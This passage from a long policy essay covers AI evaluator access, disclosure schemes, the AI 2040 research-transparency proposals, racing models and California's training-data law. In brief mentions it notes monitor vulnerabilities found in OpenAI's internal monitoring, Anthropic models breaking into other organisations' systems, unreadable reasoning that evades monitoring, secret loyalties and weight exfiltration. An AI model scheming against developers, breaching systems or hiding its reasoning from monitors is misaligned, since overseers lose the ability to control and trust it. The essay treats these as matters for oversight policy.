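OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with the four assessors, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

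- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR had proposed a broader survey.
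- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He is right that this is not employee-level access, since an employee does not negotiate a new scope for each question. His criticism about safety practices is slightly too harsh, because Apollo's work on training incentives would test something close to an alignment commitment, and Apollo can use training data and records of interventions for that test.

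Apollo's publication terms are also fairly good. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

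Conversations with employees only help if employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. METR sensibly proposed that developers let assessors interview staff in private.

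The two companies have allowed other outside work. METR lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. By 5 November, METR had also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Before the September pledges, Anthropic had said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent METR review of the incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems.

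### Who pays the assessor?

Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. METR comes close to this standard. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. But METR admitted in the pilot that it depends on companies for access, and it could not do much of its work without it.

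METR's record suggests that it can still publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions, and considered it weak evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic invited METR back, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

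Much of Anthropic's case depended on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report. An assessor can judge whether a conclusion is sound without judging whether more of the evidence could safely have been made public.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is a harder case. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay directly for the work, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading it. The two companies have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a test this arrangement plainly fails. Accenture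 is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing a partner.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company pay its own auditor at the lower levels if the auditor disclosed the payment. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from another source. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

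Cost should not be a major obstacle for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or an average of $200 million a year. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.5% of that yearly average, and AAL-3 would take 2.5% even if it cost $5 million a year. Small developers would find these sums much harder to pay, which is a good reason to ask less of companies far from the frontier. Qualified assessors are probably scarcer than money, because they have to understand frontier models well enough to notice when a test has gone wrong, and the companies compete to hire the same people.

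### The right to leave

METR let each company leave the pilot silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. A company could have completed the assessment, disliked the result and left without the public knowing it had taken part. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, the report would have looked the same as if only the other four had taken part. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out from the published report.

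METR offered this exit partly to maintain its relations with the companies, some of which might not have joined otherwise. That was a reasonable concession for a first attempt with no established template, but it would be a poor permanent rule, because no one can draw a conclusion from a company's refusal if the company is never named. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

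A simple improvement would be to announce the participants before the assessment begins. Publishing only how many companies started and finished would protect their anonymity less than it seems to, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess who had left. Companies might demand more control over the scope in exchange for giving up the option to withdraw without public notice, but they would have to negotiate that before they knew the results.

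The embedded programmes are more visible, since both companies have named their evaluators and a sudden departure would attract attention. They are still voluntary. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are closer to that model, although the companies will still choose their auditors.

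## The AI 2040 proposals: from sealed research to full public access

METR's team at Anthropic can see most of what an employee sees, but not the details of model architecture. *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, describes a world in which everyone can see those details. It recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists more transparency from AI companies among the plan's main elements.

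Neither government would trust the other's claim that it had slowed down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would therefore trace the world's AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could inspect how the other used its computing power. The project thinks they could find 98.5% of the chips. The governments would still have to agree on how much of the research in those data centres anyone else should see.

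### What leaves the data centre

The project considers three degrees of openness. Under each, customers could keep using advanced models, and the weights would stay in secure data centres. The project also considers a ban on large-scale AI research, which would leave no new research to disclose.

| Option | What leaves the research data centre | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms that would leak |
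|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic security | Finished models, which go to the data centres that serve customers | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot send information out | About 14% |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, auditors' reports with redactions, and the researchers themselves | Researchers and US and Chinese auditors; the public may get the redacted reports | About 47% |
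| Total research transparency | Finished models and nearly all code, documents and results | Everyone | About 67% |

An algorithm here means any method for building or training a model. Under algorithmic security, researchers cannot go home in the evening, because they would take their knowledge of the best algorithms with them. Redacted reports are also ruled out, because someone could hide parts of a model's weights in them. Outsiders would have to trust the people on site almost completely, because they would receive too little information to check those people's judgement.

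Filtered transparency is the closest of the three proposals to METR's work at Anthropic, but with government auditors instead of invited ones. Both governments would approve each report. The scheme would resemble total transparency if the reports had few redactions and algorithmic security if they had many.

The project recommends total research transparency, mainly because it expects this to improve regulation. Suppose officials are deciding whether to ban a new training method. If the method is secret, the only experts they can consult work for the companies they regulate. Experts at rival companies would have reason to point out recklessness, but they would share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. Publication would let academics, courts and anyone else examine the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, in *Total research transparency would be nice*, adds that outside scientists would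 no longer have to justify each request in advance, as METR had to in its pilot.

### Three databases and a narrow channel

Total research transparency still keeps some things closed. It sorts the information in a research data centre into three databases:

- The closed database holds model weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), some training data and some training settings. No human can view it directly, including the company's own researchers.
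- The internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' chains of thought. Only people inside the security boundary can read it directly.
- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the data centre, including what researchers do there. Anyone can read it.

Members of the public can ask for any item in the internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report. Everything released also goes into the public database. Outgoing data is limited to about one megabyte per second in total, and people bid for a share of that capacity in a continuous auction.

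The limit mainly protects the weights. At that speed, a thief could send out the text of a 300-page book in about a second. Sending out two terabytes of weights from a hypothetical model would take 23 days using the whole channel, and more than six years using only 1% of the traffic. The public database would keep a copy of the stolen data, which would help investigators but would also give the weights to anyone else who worked out how to decode them.

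Anyone could also buy computing time in the research data centre and get the same access as a company researcher, including the ability to experiment on partly trained models. If a developer promised never to train on the chain of thought, a sceptical graduate student could search the training code for a step that rewarded it, then compare versions of the model from before and after that step.

This would be far better evidence than any company offers today, but it would not reveal everything about a model. The project argues that a public record of training would practically end the threat of secret loyalties, which a company could train into a model to serve its own interests. But a member of the project acknowledged in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could examine it fully. Another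 commenter would rather have access to the weights than to the data and code, because many current methods of studying a model need only the weights. The project would keep the weights closed because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from public code.

### What the leak estimates can support

The project based its estimates on the kinds of progress that developers make. A new architecture is easy to describe, so it is easy to copy. Improvements that depend on huge datasets are much harder to transfer, and many of those datasets would stay closed even under total transparency. The estimate for full publication is therefore 67% rather than close to 100%.

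The project calls the numbers very rough guesses, says its members are not security experts, and invites those who are to make their own forecasts. The estimates also don't specify a time period, although an algorithm that escapes after three weeks helps a secret project much more than one that escapes after three years. They are also simple shares, so a small gain in efficiency counts the same as a discovery that changes the whole field.

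Moving from algorithmic security to filtered transparency, which lets researchers go home and auditors publish reports, adds 33 percentage points to the estimate. Opening nearly everything to the public adds only another 20. If these estimates are even roughly right, a government that lets researchers come and go has already lost much of the secrecy it hoped to keep.

### Would openness remove the motive to race?

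A company now profits from a better training method because its rivals don't have it. AI 2040 argues that companies would lose their incentive to race for better algorithms if publication gave every discovery to everyone at once.

AI 2040 best illustrates the case for total transparency with models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers want to keep the chain of thought readable, but each company has a reason to study unreadable reasoning in case a rival develops it first. Under total transparency, each company could see whether any other was trying. A company that went ahead would make its own models harder to monitor and would immediately share any gain with its competitors. Under filtered transparency, companies would again have an incentive to pursue unreadable reasoning, and one with a promising design would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that it was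 less dangerous than it looked.

The argument is sound for profits that come from secrecy, but companies have other reasons to hurry. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the launch post on the Alignment Forum, objected that it neglects the advantage of being first. A company that launches a product six months before its rivals can win customers even if everyone knows how the product works. Developers would still compete on data and computing power. Open publication did not stop research in the past. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

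*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual case for a race between countries, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Sharing algorithms would not be enough to end such a dilemma, because the country with more chips could still expect to win.

Bostrom came close to the opposite view in 2017, when he warned that sharing science would reduce the leader's advantage and make the race more competitive. The AI Futures Project can reply that he was writing about a race without an agreement, whereas Plan A limits computing power and restricts dangerous research directly, with openness as a second layer of protection.

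### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models the worry about information mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

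A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival has two options:

1. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s on average.
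2. It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth almost s − Δ.

The rival accepts defeat only if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e, which limits how safe the leader can be. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the highest possible safety level is 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.1, the limit falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%.

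A narrow lead is therefore very dangerous in this model when the teams can see it. The model's best-known conclusion is that information about capabilities tends to increase the risk, but the effect depends on what the teams knew before. The table gives illustrative figures, calculated from the model's assumptions, for the average chance of disaster with two teams and an enmity of 0.8. They assume that a leader that knows its rival's capability chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing its lead.

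| What each team knows | Capabilities between 0 and 0.6 | Capabilities between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 63% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 7% |
| Both capabilities | 75% | 19% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but no real developer is ignorant of its own models. Disclosure moves developers from the second row to the third. When capabilities cannot differ much, this lowers the risk slightly, because a team that can see its rival is weaker no longer has to guard against a strong one. When capabilities can differ a lot, most teams are far enough apart to be safe, but disclosure nearly triples the risk because the few that are close together learn how close they are.

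Publishing algorithms would also narrow the gap, which is harmful in the model unless enmity falls too. If the gap Δ fell from 0.4 to 0.1 while enmity e fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the leader could still maintain a safety level of 0.5. The AI Futures Project is in effect betting on such a fall in enmity, since companies have less reason to fight over a discovery they will all share. Enmity seems more likely to fall among companies that compete for profit than between two governments that fear each other's armies.

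### Races with an agreement

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, and no team can punish another. Later researchers have relaxed some of the original assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, for example, study how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety.

The model closest to Plan A is *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which AI firms can agree to slow down but see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before rivals respond, so faster disclosure makes cheating less tempting. If a firm gained one month's lead for every month it cheated, cutting the delay from six months to one would shorten its lead by five months. Total research transparency would cut the delay much further for work in the licensed data centres, but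 not for work in a secret one.

Learning that it is behind can still push a developer to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and found that falling behind drove them toward the unsafe kind. Full publication would show trailing developers exactly how far behind they were, but it would also give them the means to catch up. A simplified game played by individuals is only weak evidence of how companies or states would behave.

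The project's claim is therefore much more plausible within an enforced agreement than without one. A developer that unilaterally published all its algorithms would mostly help its competitors. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project's own analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If that happened, the race would resume between rivals with similar algorithms and small leads, which *Racing to the Precipice* suggests is the most dangerous case.

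### Fewer reasons to look for bad results

The project concedes that total transparency might encourage "safety theater", in which companies avoid experiments that could embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggested confidential reviews of internal models for the same reason. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the results.

Public access to experiments would partly solve this problem. If a company avoided a test, a university could buy computing time and run it. But somebody has to think of the test and pay for it. A company's own staff are often the first to notice that a model is behaving oddly, and they may be more willing to start investigating if they can do so privately for a week than if every search appears in a public log.

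### Misuse, secret projects and surveillance

The project also accepts that published algorithms would help secret projects, so it tries to limit new algorithmic discoveries and have most progress come from larger training runs, which are easier to monitor. In a LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project estimated a chance of around 10% that a secret project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

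This estimate does not cover every kind of misuse. People have already downloaded many open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. The commenter who raised the advantage of being first also warned that a newly published technique might make those models dangerously capable. A safer rule would delay publication of any method that works on ordinary hardware, but then officials would have to decide in advance which methods were dangerous, and the public could not check their decisions.

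Many groups could use what was published. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Another commenter on the launch post pointed out that publication cannot be undone, and argued that this much uncertainty favours policies that governments can change later. This is a strong argument for starting with filtered transparency, because a government that does so can still publish more later.

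*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the monitoring that supports the deal would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. Plan A would reserve some computing power for services that keep no user data, but would cap it at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a millionth of the cap for services without that protection. A member of the project replied that Plan A would still work if the private share were much larger. If so, the project should enlarge it, since the public can learn how a model works without officials being able to read its users' conversations.

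### Would anyone agree to it?

AI 2040 predicts that leading AI companies and much of the US government would dislike total transparency, because companies would lose trade secrets and the government would give a rival information it could use against the United States. Cotra thinks the scheme would require "strong-arming" the world's most powerful companies into giving up extremely valuable intellectual property. She expects a more limited system of outside audits instead.

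Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that forced publication would weaken property rights and discourage companies from making new discoveries. AI 2040 replies that it wants to discourage such discoveries, because nobody can take an algorithm back once people know it. Krier's objection is stronger for discoveries that make models safer or cheaper to run, since companies would have less reason to pay for those too.

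Krier also doubts that China would let the public see what its regulators do and why. Some commentators quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* think that China would reject any deal that preserved an American lead, and that the United States would insist on keeping its lead. Publishing the algorithms would remove part of that lead, which might make the deal more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States.

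Openness would not settle disputes either. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company publishes early results on models that keep learning as they work. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train their models but objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. The project answers that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present one, and that it would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. That is reasonable for a first draft, but two governments would probably want to know how they will settle disputes before opening their laboratories to each other.

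According to Friedman, individual contributors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening. One of them wrote in the discussion of Krier's objections that the deal could work with filtered rather than total research transparency. The two governments could still check each other's use of computing power. But by the project's own reasoning, companies would again have secrets worth racing for, and a reason to play down the dangers when reporting to auditors.

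## Why the levels are hard to define

A disclosure scheme has to specify what information developers disclose, who reads it, what triggers disclosure, who checks the information and what happens to developers that don't comply. The main schemes differ on all five points.

| Scheme | Information | Reader | Trigger | Check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | Safety tests, limitations, effects on society | Public | Release of a significant new model | None | Damage to reputation |
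| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 items on a model, its inputs and its use | Public | A new edition of the index | Scorers check that the information is there, not that it is true | A low score |
| Frontier Model Forum's tiers | Biological tests | Public, trusted networks or evaluators | A completed test | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, incidents, risks of internal use | Public and a state office | Release, a three-month schedule or an incident | Attorney General, if something looks wrong | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
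| EU AI Act | Technical documents, training content, risk reports, incidents | AI Office, national authorities, customers, public | Entry to the EU market, a request or an incident | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Charnock and colleagues' reports | Capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internal models | Public summary, with details for regulators and evaluators | Every 90 days or a significant change | Outside evaluators, if the developer admits them | None of its own |
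| METR's work at Anthropic | Most of what an employee can see | METR, which publishes its findings | Continuous | METR | A critical public report |
| AI 2040's total research transparency | Nearly all code, documents and results | Everyone | Continuous | Government auditors, and anyone who buys computing time | Left to the two governments |

Most of these schemes give the public less information than they give some other reader, and most let the developer decide first what is too sensitive to publish. They differ most in the last two columns. METR's team sees a great deal at Anthropic, but only by invitation. California can fine large developers but requires only short documents. The EU comes closest to combining detailed information with real penalties.

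### No single ladder

It is tempting to arrange schemes or developers on one ladder, from least to most transparent. This doesn't work, because a developer can be open with one reader and closed to another. Here are two invented developers:

| Reader | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A 90-page system card with every test score | Two pages and a risk class |
| Outside assessor | The same product that customers use | Training logs, source code and interviews with staff |

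A hospital comparing models would learn more from Dogwood, but someone checking whether a developer kept a promise about training would learn more from Elm, because the assessor could search the logs and publish a conclusion.

Suppose a rating agency awards up to three points for each reader. Dogwood gets three for the public and one for the assessor, Elm gets the reverse, and they tie at four. If the agency counts the public twice, Dogwood wins by seven to five, and if it counts the assessor twice, Elm wins by the same score. The agency can't work out which weights to use from facts about either company. Real companies differ in this way too. SaferAI scores OpenAI well above Google DeepMind on promises to the public and well below it on promises to governments and peers.

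One developer is more transparent overall than another only if it discloses at least as much to every reader on every subject. Suppose a policy covers six subjects, and two developers are equally likely to disclose more on each, independently of the other subjects and with no ties. The chance that the same developer leads on all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Real developers are more consistent across subjects than this, so the true figure is higher, but a detailed policy will still produce many pairs of developers that nobody can rank.

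Even disclosures about a single subject may not fit on one scale. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the transparency of training data into documentation and access. Documentation describes the data or its supply chain, such as who collected it and under what licence. Access ranges from membership queries, which tell a person whether a particular document is in the data, through samples to the full dataset. Even the full dataset would not show what the developer paid the people who labelled it, so full access is not simply the highest level of disclosure. A novelist who wants to know whether her book is in the data needs only a membership query, which reveals far less to competitors than the full dataset would.

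### What counts as a new model?

A rule that applies to each new model has to define what counts as a new model. AB 2013, California's law on training data, requires a developer to post its documentation before releasing a system or a "substantial modification" to one. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), an update is substantial if it materially changes how the system works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. OpenAI's filing covers all its systems at once and is so general that few updates would make it inaccurate.

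The EU requires a summary for each model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model, and applies its account of the data to all later releases of Astra. The summary also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic training data for Astra. OpenAI can reasonably call Astra a new model, but it learned some of what it knows from its predecessors, and a fault in the synthetic data they generated could have passed to it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 in the same way, so a reader tracing such a fault would have to work through several summaries that OpenAI presents as separate.

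"Release" is also hard to define, as Google showed when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available but called it experimental. "Significant change" is similarly hard to define for internal models. Allison-Hope and Wallace note that some readers are interested in the model, some in the whole AI system and some in the corporation. Fixed reporting deadlines, such as the 90-day limit proposed for internal models, avoid part of the problem.

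### Where the threshold falls

Thresholds determine which companies have to disclose anything. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not California's threshold for a frontier model. Models don't suddenly become dangerous at either threshold.

Synthetic data makes compute harder to count. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on training a model and another 3 × 10^25 on generating its training data with an older model. The developer exceeds California's threshold only if both count, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A definition written for models trained mostly on human writing may not settle whether generating the data counts.

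Developers have more discretion when the threshold is defined by a word such as "frontier". OpenAI used that discretion when it decided that GPT-4.1 was not "frontier". A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to the actual concern, but developers usually run the tests themselves, and under rules like the Frontier Model Forum's, a missing result can itself reveal information.

AB 2013 has no size threshold, according to Popular AI. A two-person company that fine-tunes an open model to write advertisements for Californian florists has the same disclosure duty as OpenAI. The law therefore covers small but capable models that a size threshold would miss, but it also requires a lot of paperwork from companies whose data few people need to know about.

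### How much is a "high-level summary"?

AB 2013 is the clearest example of a law that specifies the subject of a disclosure but not the amount of detail. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text, which requires "a high-level summary of the datasets" and lists 12 topics it must cover. The law does not define "high-level", and Mondaq noted that the state had published no guidance on how to comply without revealing trade secrets.

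The table compares OpenAI's statements on these topics in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* with those in its EU summary for Astra.

| AB 2013 topic | California filing, for all systems | EU summary, for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Names Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and gives other sources by type |
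| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world | Gives some specific aims, such as filling gaps in scarce languages |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | The same, with a short description of each |
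| Copyright, trademarks, patents | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain | Describes steps to avoid sites known for piracy |
| Bought or licensed | Mentions partnerships | "Other", in answer to a yes-or-no question on commercial licences |
| Personal information | May be present | Filters reduce it |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be present | No entry |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Filters for quality, duplicates, safety and illegal content |
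| Period of collection | From about 2018, still continuing | Web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Dates of first use | 2021 | No entry |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, with three of the models named |

The California filing is a few paragraphs long and names no dataset. It mentions every topic at least indirectly, so OpenAI can argue that it complies. But a reader could not use it to choose between two OpenAI models, or between OpenAI and most of its competitors.

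The two documents also give different dates for when collection began. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the oldest web pages presumably came from someone else's crawl, but neither document explains this.

The EU summary is more useful, mostly where the template requires a number or a name. The template also calls for a list of the domains from which the developer collected the most content, but OpenAI gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. The novelist still can't find out whether OpenAI collected content from a particular pirate library. The Commission may reject this answer.

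Other California filings vary more in format than in substance:

- Anthropic goes through the topics one by one, with more explanation than OpenAI. According to Mondaq, it discloses that it uses a general-purpose web crawler and describes personal information as "incidentally" present, but it identifies no specific datasets either.
- Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) also follows the law's list. It states directly that the company uses licensed data, which OpenAI does not, but for the purpose of the data it offers little beyond the company's mission to unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)".
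- xAI published what it called a high-level disclosure on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California over the law, according to PPC Land (2026).

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the style of Anthropic's filing that a chatbot wrote all of it, and that the company and its peers do not take the law seriously. Style is weak evidence of who wrote a document, and a machine-written filing could still be accurate. The filings' thin content is better evidence for his claim that the companies do not take the law seriously.

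Shen and colleagues call it a specification gap when a law requires less than its goal needs. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to say whether their training data include personal information, but a person who wants to check how a developer used their data needs some form of access. Outsiders can't fill the gap by questioning the model, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. Omissions are especially hard to find. Researchers have ways to test whether a developer used a dataset it lists, but to find one it left out, they have to guess what to look for.

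### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague for a company to know what it must publish. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case proceeds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length.

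On vagueness, the judge conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but pointed to the precise list of topics that follows it. He added that xAI, which objected that the law does not define "dataset", had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. This is a fair answer to a company that says it cannot tell which subjects to cover, but it leaves unclear how much a developer must write on each, and the law's list is not exhaustive.

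PPC Land reports that California declined to rule out enforcement against xAI, which helped persuade the judge that xAI had a right to sue. So even the office that enforces the law had not told xAI whether its short filing was enough.

The free-speech claim came closer to success. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech, and found a "distinct possibility" but not a likelihood that xAI would win. One open question is whether the law requires more than consumers need. xAI's objections become stronger as the state demands more detail, which gives California a reason to interpret its law narrowly. On appeal, the state's lawyers have stressed that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, according to Popular AI.

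The appeal court heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

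AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the Attorney General would have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. A successful case would probably do more to define "high-level" than the statute does.

### Exceptions for secrecy

Nearly every scheme, from the Seoul commitments to SB 53, lets developers withhold some information. If a developer decides when that exception applies, it can use the exception to avoid the disclosure rule altogether.

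AB 2013 exempts three kinds of system, such as those used only to operate aircraft, but the section that sets out the disclosure duty has no exception for trade secrets. Developers have achieved much the same effect by writing in general terms. This is worse for readers than an explicit exception, because they can see where a report has been redacted but not where a phrase like OpenAI's "a variety of techniques" leaves something out.

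Claims of secrecy are also hard to test. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's argument too abstract, because the company had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. To prove that a secret deserves protection, a developer has to describe it in some detail. It could do this privately, to a court or a regulator, and the same approach would work for disclosure in general. A good exception would require the developer to name the kind of information it withheld, give a reason and an expiry date, and identify an independent reader who has seen the full text.

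### What different readers want

If the levels depend on the reader, it helps to know what readers want. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits, and reported whether each was provided by the AI tool they had used most recently or one they used regularly.

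The researchers converted importance to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. For example, users gave the features an average importance of 81.9, and 46.9% reported having them, which leaves a gap of 35 points.

| Finding | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between importance and availability | 35 | 17 | 22 |
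| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Gap for labels showing how confident the model is | 55 | 29 | 30 |

(A note to one of the study's figures gives slightly different averages, including 19.4 for builders.)

The three groups mostly wanted the same things, above all accuracy and privacy, but they differed much more in what they thought they already had. Anyone can read a system card, but most users have never heard of one, and those who have rate it as less useful than builders do.

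People's priorities also changed with context. When asked to pick the three most useful features, 12% of users included limits on what a tool is suitable for in an everyday task, compared with 44% for a health question. The share of builders who picked at least one feature about the company's rules and oversight rose from 56% when judging an answer to 77% when choosing between models.

Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve everyone, but the evidence better supports the narrower claim that no single document can. If people want similar information but most cannot find or understand it, a developer could use the same facts to write a plain page for users and a technical report for experts.

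The study measured what people believed was available rather than what was actually available. About 30% of respondents couldn't say whether their tool had independent audits, and the researchers left "don't know" answers out of the availability figures. They also recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so the results for that group are less certain. The survey mostly concerned everyday use of AI tools, so it provides little guidance on how much of a dangerous test a regulator should see.

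### A scale for one promise

Levels should be easiest to define for a single promise, such as not training a model on its chain of thought. Ajeya Cotra and METR reported that companies intend to avoid too much of this training or deny doing it intentionally, and that several have done it by accident.

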